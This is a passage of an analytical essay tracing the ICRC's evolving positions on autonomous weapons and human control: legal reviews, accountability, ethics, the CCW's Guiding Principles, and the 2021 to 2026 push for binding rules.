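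If a weapon's effects were too unpredictable, the reviewer could reject it or require more human control. The ICRC noted that requiring more control might limit or even remove the weapon's autonomy. National reviews could therefore limit autonomy, but each limit would apply to only one weapon in one country.

### Development, activation and operation

People can control an autonomous weapon at three stages. During development, engineers decide what it can recognise and do. At activation, a commander decides to use it in a particular place for a particular period. During operation, it searches for targets and attacks them, and a person may or may not be able to supervise or stop it.

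Nobody disputed that humans control the first two stages. The ICRC asked whether that control is "sufficient to overcome minimal or no human control at this last stage", and left the question open. It also asked whether it was ethically enough for a person to set a weapon's parameters and then decide to deploy it, or whether they had to apply their own judgement to each attack.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studies military targeting, gave the Versoix meeting reasons to think that human control before a weapon is activated could be enough. Using NATO's targeting procedure as her example, she explained that people choose the targets, pick a weapon to suit the task and restrict where and when it operates before anyone activates it. People largely controlled the process as a whole, even if they did not control the final step. She accepted that this might no longer be true of a weapon that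 developed its own target list.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 was more worried about how broadly people might come to define an "attack". He understood an attack as a military action limited in time and space, and he understood the law to require a human judgement about each attack. If a commander could launch a weapon to search for targets over a wide area and count everything it hit as one attack, a single judgement would cover many uses of force in places the commander could not foresee.

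The disagreement affects when a commander has to apply the law. If activation is the attack, a commander can assess proportionality once, at that moment. If each use of force is a separate attack, the commander has to ensure that each one is lawful, perhaps without knowing where it will happen. The ICRC wrote in its account of the meeting that this "remained unclear from the discussion".

Time matters under either reading. Suppose a commander activates a weapon at noon to attack vehicles in an empty valley, and it strikes at six, after refugees have arrived. The commander's judgement at noon was sound, but the attack may now be disproportionate. The rule on precautions requires attackers to call off an attack when that becomes apparent, but nobody is in a position to notice. Early control can make up for the lack of later control only while the facts the commander relied on remain true. That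 is why existing weapons are much more acceptable when they operate for short periods in empty surroundings.

### The dispute over an "accountability gap"

Some critics feared that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, courts could not convict anyone. War crimes generally require knowledge or intent. A programmer may not know where an army will use the weapon, and a commander may not know what it will attack. Norway raised this concern at the CCW in April 2016.

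The ICRC thought criminal liability was clear in some cases. Someone who deliberately programmed a weapon to commit war crimes would be liable, as would a commander who sent an anti-personnel weapon into a populated area knowing it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. A commander who knowingly used a weapon with unpredictable effects might also be liable if a court found the decision reckless.

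Paola Gaeta, a professor of international criminal law, told the Versoix meeting that the size of any gap in criminal responsibility depends on the mental standard a court applies. At the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer or operator intended the weapon to attack civilians or knew with certainty that it would. Under Additional Protocol I's standard of "wilful killing", the prosecutor would only have to prove that they willingly accepted the risk. The gap is much narrower under that standard, which binds every state that has joined the Protocol.

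States can also be responsible without proof of a guilty mind. If a state's forces violate the law with an autonomous weapon, the state owes full reparation, including compensation to victims. The ICRC added that a state would be responsible for using a weapon it had not properly tested or reviewed.

The ICRC's view on accountability softened within six months. In October 2015 it said it was "unclear how responsibility could be attributed" for a weapon's unpredictable acts. By April 2016 it had concluded that there "might not be an accountability gap" as long as a person responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon could be identified. Philip Spoerri had made a similar argument at San Remo in 2011.

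Responsibility is still hard to assign when a commander uses a weapon that passed its review, in the conditions the reviewers approved, and it attacks civilians for a reason nobody foresaw. The state would owe compensation, but probably nobody would have committed a crime. This difficulty also comes from unpredictability, so accountability as a separate argument adds less to the case for limits than the campaigners' language suggests.

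### The case for relying on existing law

The UK was the clearest opponent of new rules. In April 2015 it described legal review as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing", a statement Article 36 later quoted to disagree with it. That November it called international humanitarian law "appropriate and sufficient". In 2016 it said a pre-emptive ban was unnecessary if states ensured they could use a weapon lawfully before approving it, and that responsibility lay with the human operator. The UK also thought it "too soon to ban something we cannot define".

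At Versoix, John Stroud-Turp of the Ministry of Defence also objected on practical grounds that a ban would hold back research that might make weapons more precise and better at distinguishing targets from civilians. If he was right, a ban could put civilians at greater risk.

Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey also told the CCW in April 2016 that existing law was sufficient, according to Wareham. But the Netherlands opposed deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and suggested a guide to good practice in legal reviews that would include such control. Such a guide would in effect set a common standard, although states could ignore it.

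China and India questioned national legal reviews themselves. China called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and India asked the states that carried them out how often they had rejected a weapon. Zhang Xinli, a Chinese colonel who spoke at Versoix, worried that too much emphasis on the reviews could give states a legal pretext for developing weapons they should not. Article 36 (2015) asked whether governments that wanted no new law thought international law was already perfect, and if so, why they had a convention for developing it.

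The ICRC and the UK were closer than these exchanges suggest. Both held that existing law applied to autonomous weapons and that states should review them thoroughly, and Lawand praised the UK for promoting reviews. The ICRC even thought that existing law already required some human control over attacks. They disagreed about who should determine how much control was needed. The UK was content for each state to decide as it reviewed its own weapons, while the ICRC wanted states to decide together. The ICRC had the better argument on this point, because the UK's approach offered no way to resolve a disagreement between two states that had both reviewed their weapons in good faith.

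### Reviews, definitions or human control

The April 2016 paper set out three approaches, which states could combine:

- **Strengthen national reviews**, so that each state checks its own weapons more thoroughly.
- **Define the problematic weapons**, then set limits on autonomy for the weapons that fit the definition.
- **Work out the human control that law and ethics require**, and set limits on autonomy to preserve it.

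The ICRC preferred to start from human control while work on legal reviews continued. It thought that defining the weapons might eventually also show which ones needed regulation or prohibition, but governments already broadly agreed that humans must keep control, which gave them a starting point.

Definitions were a less promising place to start. At the April 2016 meeting, ten states offered detailed definitions, while China, India and Russia declined to give any. India called the proposals "self-serving", on the grounds that states wrote them to prohibit some weapons or whitewash others. The British definition still covered no existing weapon.

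Starting from human control also suited the legal argument, because it focused on what a person must know and do to obey the law. The ICRC identified five things to examine: the weapon's predictability, its reliability, human intervention at each stage of its life, the user's knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and accountability afterwards. Engineers could improve the first two, but the other three depend on how armed forces train and organise people.

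However, there was less agreement on human control than the ICRC's account implied. France had called "meaningful human control" too vague. The US thought the phrase too narrow and equivalent to a ban, and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also thought the phrase implied a ban, which it welcomed. Wareham wrote that requiring meaningful human control and banning fully autonomous weapons would have the same result. A government opposed to a ban therefore had reason to resist any precise account of control, even while it endorsed the general idea.

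The ICRC asked that the CCW's Review Conference in December 2016 direct future work towards deciding where to set limits on autonomy. On 15 April, states agreed on weaker recommendations, which proposed a formal group of experts to identify the weapons' characteristics, draw up a working definition and explore "possible recommendations on options". On control, delegates settled on the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which the meeting's chair, Michael Biontino, described as a rapprochement between the two camps.

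## From human control to internationally agreed limits

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in November 2017. By its second meeting, in April 2018, few governments disputed that humans must keep control of weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Bonnie Docherty told delegates that virtually all states held this view and that it gave them a basis for starting negotiations in 2019. Before the GGE's August meeting, the World Economic Forum published *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control* (2018), an article written on the ICRC's behalf. In it, the ICRC called the agreement "the easy part" and said the hard part was deciding how much control law and ethics require.

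*Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the ICRC's statement to the 2017 meeting, had already outlined an answer: predictability, supervision by someone able to intervene, and restrictions on where, when and against what an army uses the weapon. The ICRC spent the next two years working out what these involved.

### The ethical argument

On 28 and 29 August 2017 the ICRC brought 14 outside experts to Geneva to discuss whether ethics, independently of law, required human control. They included Heather Roff, Mary Wareham and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Neil Davison wrote up the results in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Durham is not among the five ICRC staff it lists as participants.

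Better technology might remove some objections to autonomous weapons, such as the fear that they will mistake civilians for soldiers. The ICRC concentrated on objections based on human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility, which would apply even to a weapon that worked perfectly.

The concern about agency is that nobody intends the particular attack. Someone who fires a remote-controlled missile can intend to hit a specific vehicle at a specific place and time, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon intends only that it hit vehicles of a certain type, somewhere in an area, within the next few hours. Someone who lays a landmine likewise does not know who will step on it. A cruise missile is different, even if it flies for an hour, because somebody has chosen what it will hit. Autonomy also removes a chance for mercy, because a soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy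 whom the law allows them to shoot, but the weapon attacks whenever it detects something that matches the target signature.

The argument from dignity is that it matters how people die as well as whether they do. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, said that people targeted by machines "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This objection is unusual in the law of weapons because it is about how somebody became a target, whereas earlier campaigns, such as those against poison gas and landmines, were about the harm the weapons did. It applies even to soldiers whom their enemies may lawfully kill.

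Moral responsibility, as the ICRC used the term, requires a justification. A commander can accept legal responsibility for everything an autonomous weapon does. But if the weapon kills a soldier, investigators may find only that the soldier matched the target signature. Nobody could justify killing that soldier in those circumstances, because nobody had considered them.

The main argument against requiring a human decision is that autonomous weapons might be more precise and kill fewer civilians, in which case the requirement would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC replied that precision depends on how people design and use a weapon, and that claims of lower risk to civilians lacked evidence. This is a fair answer for now. But if such evidence were found, somebody would have to weigh the lives of civilians against the dignity of the soldiers targeted, and the ICRC offered no way of doing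 so.

The ICRC (2021) later gave a better reply. It said the useful comparison was between a person using an ordinary weapon and a person using an autonomous one, who knows less about what the weapon will hit. But it went too far in concluding that autonomy reduces precision and accuracy. A shell that homes in on a tank may well be more accurate than one that lands where the gunner aimed. In 2018, the ICRC had also accepted that autonomy might be justified against incoming fire too fast for soldiers to respond to.

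Opinion polls gave the ICRC's position some support. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. In an earlier survey, 81% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons but only 53% opposed remote-controlled drones, which suggests that people object to autonomy in particular. The ICRC warned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, and that respondents may have understood the term differently. The polls were also a poor guide to what governments would do. Opposition was highest in Russia, at 69%, yet the Russian government was among the firmest opponents of new rules.

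All three ethical concerns are most acute when the target is a person. The ICRC concluded that these concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, and might also restrict weapons aimed at objects if people could die in the attack. In April 2016 the type of target had been one of eight factors for a legal reviewer to consider, but the ethical argument made it a possible ground for prohibition.

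### Three elements of human control

In November 2018 the ICRC submitted a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, to the annual meeting of CCW members. In its news release for the meeting, the ICRC asked states to decide what levels of supervision, predictability and reliability they required, and what restrictions to place on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, operating time and movement. It had given legal reviewers mostly the same factors in 2016, but now it was asking governments to negotiate over them. As the ICRC (2019) later explained, a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct and better legal reviews would all depend on the same understanding of human control. States could therefore work on that understanding before they agreed on what form the limits should take.

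The ICRC (2019) explained the three elements to the GGE on 26 March 2019. It had discussed them with robotics and artificial intelligence researchers at a round table on 7 and 8 June 2018. Davison wrote the ICRC's report of that meeting, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), and the ICRC gave the GGE a three-page version as a working paper in August 2019.

Supervision is useful only if the operator knows what the weapon is doing and what is happening around the target, has time to act, and has a working link to the weapon. The ICRC based this requirement on the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It said that using a weapon nobody could stop would probably be unlawful if circumstances were reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack unlawful. Such a rule would be hard to follow when using underwater weapons like CAPTOR, which nobody could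 contact once they were in place.

Even a supervisor with a working link may not be in control. Operators can trust a machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, or feel that it has taken moral responsibility from them. The ethics report gave the example of an airliner whose autopilot failed and whose pilot did not understand the situation well enough to respond correctly. With a very fast weapon, the operator may be able to intervene only after the first mistaken attack. The ICRC therefore treated supervision as an "absolute minimum".

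On predictability, the technical report distinguished between knowing how a system works and knowing what will result from using it. The operator of an air-defence gun that follows simple rules knows how it will respond to a rocket, but not when a rocket will come. If the gun relied on machine learning, the operator might not know how it would respond either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had found 49 existing weapons that met the ICRC's definition of autonomous. Most existing autonomous weapons used simple software, so their record is weak evidence about weapons that learn from data.

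Machine learning can also fail in ways a person never would. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle. In a war, the enemy would have a strong incentive to try similar tricks.

In March 2019 the ICRC said that a weapon would be unlawful if its software could set its own goals, or learn or change after deployment. It said the commander's judgement at activation would "immediately become invalid". One participant had earlier raised this as a doubt at Versoix.

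The ICRC was less clear about weapons that learn during development and then stay fixed. It described machine-learning algorithms in general as unpredictable by design, and said that any weapon unpredictable by design would be unlawful. Together, these statements imply that almost every weapon that uses machine learning to choose targets would be unlawful, yet the ICRC spoke only of "fundamental concerns" about them. A fixed algorithm can be impossible to explain and still perform consistently in the conditions its developers tested. The better reason for caution is that no test can cover every situation a weapon will face in war, especially when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

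Operational constraints make surprises less likely by limiting a weapon to a simple task, a small area and a short time. The ICRC found examples in civilian industry. An American standard for factory robots requires an emergency stop that overrides all other controls, and barriers to keep people out while the robot works by itself, and the robot must stop if somebody enters anyway. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole working life of an aircraft type. Standards for self-driving cars were still being developed. The ICRC concluded that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as strict as civilian ones.

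The factory robot comparison supports keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, but it also shows how difficult that is. A factory controls who goes near the robot, and nobody is trying to fool it. An army can control access to a base in the same way, but it can't fence off a city. The ICRC accepted that operational constraints alone would be enough only "in the narrowest of circumstances".

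### Software that recommends targets

An army could avoid rules on autonomous weapons by having software choose the targets and a person press the button. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, published on 6 June 2019, extended the idea of human control to such "decision-support" systems, including those that advise on whom to detain. The ICRC acknowledged that faster analysis could help commanders spare civilians. But if software recommends targets faster than people can check them, human approval becomes a formality. The ICRC suggested that these systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed".

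This limit was much looser than those the ICRC proposed for weapons. It did not say how long a person needs to make a decision, or who should judge whether the person had enough time.

In the same paper, the ICRC quoted IBM's principle that the purpose of artificial intelligence is to "augment – not replace – human intelligence". Durham's essay that September used almost the same words, with "judgment" in place of "intelligence".

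### What the ICRC asked for in 2019

On 27 March 2019 the ICRC told the GGE that autonomous weapons raised the question of whether states needed new "policies, standards or rules". Policies and standards need not be legally binding, so this was not yet a demand for a treaty. The ICRC said existing law limited autonomy but did not establish how much supervision a weapon needed or how much unpredictability was tolerable. It saw "serious questions" about whether states should clarify the law or write new law. At a minimum, it said, states urgently needed a common understanding of human control. The ICRC repeated that legal reviews were "not a substitute" for agreed limits.

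The ICRC also asked which of two designs a requirement for human control might follow:

- **Direct or remote control over all weapons, with exceptions.** This would generally exclude autonomous weapons. A system such as Iron Dome would need an exemption.
- **Meaningful control over autonomous weapons, with prohibitions.** Iron Dome would be acceptable if people kept enough control over it and it was not on the prohibited list.

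The ICRC had reservations about the campaigners' proposal to ban "fully autonomous weapons". It agreed that a weapon beyond any human control would almost certainly be unlawful, but many states had already said they did not intend to develop such weapons. A ban on them alone would leave out many weapons that armies were using or developing.

In its November 2019 statement to CCW members, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons*, the ICRC was firmer about the substance, saying that states clearly needed limits both on the types of autonomous weapons and on the situations in which armies use them. It still left states to choose between policies, standards and binding rules.

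### The eleven Guiding Principles

Governments disagreed about whether to write any new rules at all. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the 2019 meetings, recorded these positions:

| Proposal | Supporters |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty to prohibit or regulate the weapons | Many states |
| A political declaration, possibly leading to a code of conduct | France, Germany |
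| Better legal reviews and more sharing of information | Argentina and others |
| A document explaining how existing law applies | Portugal |
| No new law | Australia, Israel, Russia, the US and others |

The ICRC did not fit neatly into any of these groups. Like the supporters of a treaty, it thought existing law left important questions open, but it was also willing to consider a declaration. The US argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. Russia said autonomy was not necessarily a problem, since many existing weapons had it.

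In November 2019, CCW members adopted eleven Guiding Principles, affirming that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use. Other principles cover legal reviews, hacking, the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and the protection of peaceful technology. Under another, states should not anthropomorphise the weapons when making policy. None prohibits a weapon or limits its targets, area or operating time.

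States had agreed on ten of the principles in 2018, and the one they added in 2019 comes closest to the ICRC's concerns. It requires "human–machine interaction" to ensure that people can use a weapon lawfully, but allows this interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life. The principle therefore leaves open a question the ICRC had asked in 2016, whether programming and activation provide enough human involvement, and a government could argue that they do.

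The GGE's 2019 report also stopped using "human control" on its own. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal to the US delegation, which preferred "human judgement". Australia and the US had complained that "control" could be interpreted in different, even contradictory, ways. The ICRC welcomed the report, including the new principle, even though it had spent two years trying to define "human control". CCW members told the GGE to spend the next two years clarifying and developing "aspects of the normative and operational framework", wording that both supporters and opponents of new law could accept.

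### The call for binding rules in 2021

On 12 May 2021, while Durham was still director, the ICRC asked states for new, legally binding rules. The ICRC acknowledged that until then it had left open what form the limits should take. It now recommended that states:

- **prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons**, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
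- **prohibit autonomous weapons that target people**;
- **restrict all other autonomous weapons**, for example by allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, limiting how long and how widely they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring effective supervision.

The ICRC had come to think that only binding law would offer enough certainty and stability. It warned that a software upgrade, or simply a change in military doctrine, could make many remote-controlled weapons autonomous. Without agreed limits, it expected armies to use such weapons against people, in towns and for longer periods, and feared that these practices would weaken existing legal protections.

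It had also added a legal argument to the ethical case against anti-personnel weapons. A military radar remains a lawful target, but a soldier who surrenders does not, and a civilian who takes part in the fighting becomes one. Either change can happen between a weapon's launch and its attack, and no fixed description can cover all the ways people surrender or join a fight.

The legal argument explains the ICRC's proposed limits better than the argument from dignity does. The ICRC would prohibit an autonomous weapon aimed at a soldier on foot, but might allow one aimed at a tank with soldiers inside. If "death by algorithm" is an affront to the first soldier's dignity, it would seem to be an affront to the tank crew's too. The legal difference is that a tank is much less likely than a soldier on foot to stop being a lawful target before the weapon strikes.

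The ICRC still did not say how much predictability was enough. It suggested that armies use these weapons only where there are no civilians. Read strictly, that could rule out a missile defence that protects a town. But the ICRC offered the suggestion as an example of a restriction, and said it wanted to discuss with states exactly what the rules would cover.

### Negotiations after 2021

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) sets out the legal case in more detail but does not address ethics, the Martens Clause or accountability. It also excludes decision-support software, including the systems that worried the ICRC in June 2019. In 2025 the ICRC noted that armies were rapidly bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, and using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. It warned that the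 strict limits in existing practice, which it had cited in 2021 as a model for new rules, were at risk.

In 2026 the ICRC reissued *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* with an executive summary and editorial changes. In the summary, the ICRC says that commanders must make sure every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever might trigger it, for as long as the weapon is active and throughout its area of operation. This bears on whether one judgement at activation could cover many later uses of force, a question left open at Versoix. On the ICRC's reading it could, but only if the commander had considered all of them, which is possible only under strict constraints. The ICRC now says that a new instrument "must" contain the two prohibitions it recommended in 2021. Its proposed restrictions also include self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

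The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reported that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. According to the article, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US and Russia, the main opponents of new law in 2019, still did not support a treaty. The Science Diplomat reported that the US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could block a treaty there.

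Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. When campaigners raised that possibility in 2019, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin noted that a state would have to lead and pay for the negotiations, and that none of the technologically advanced military powers had shown clear interest. If those powers didn't join, the treaty would not bind many of the states most able to build the weapons.
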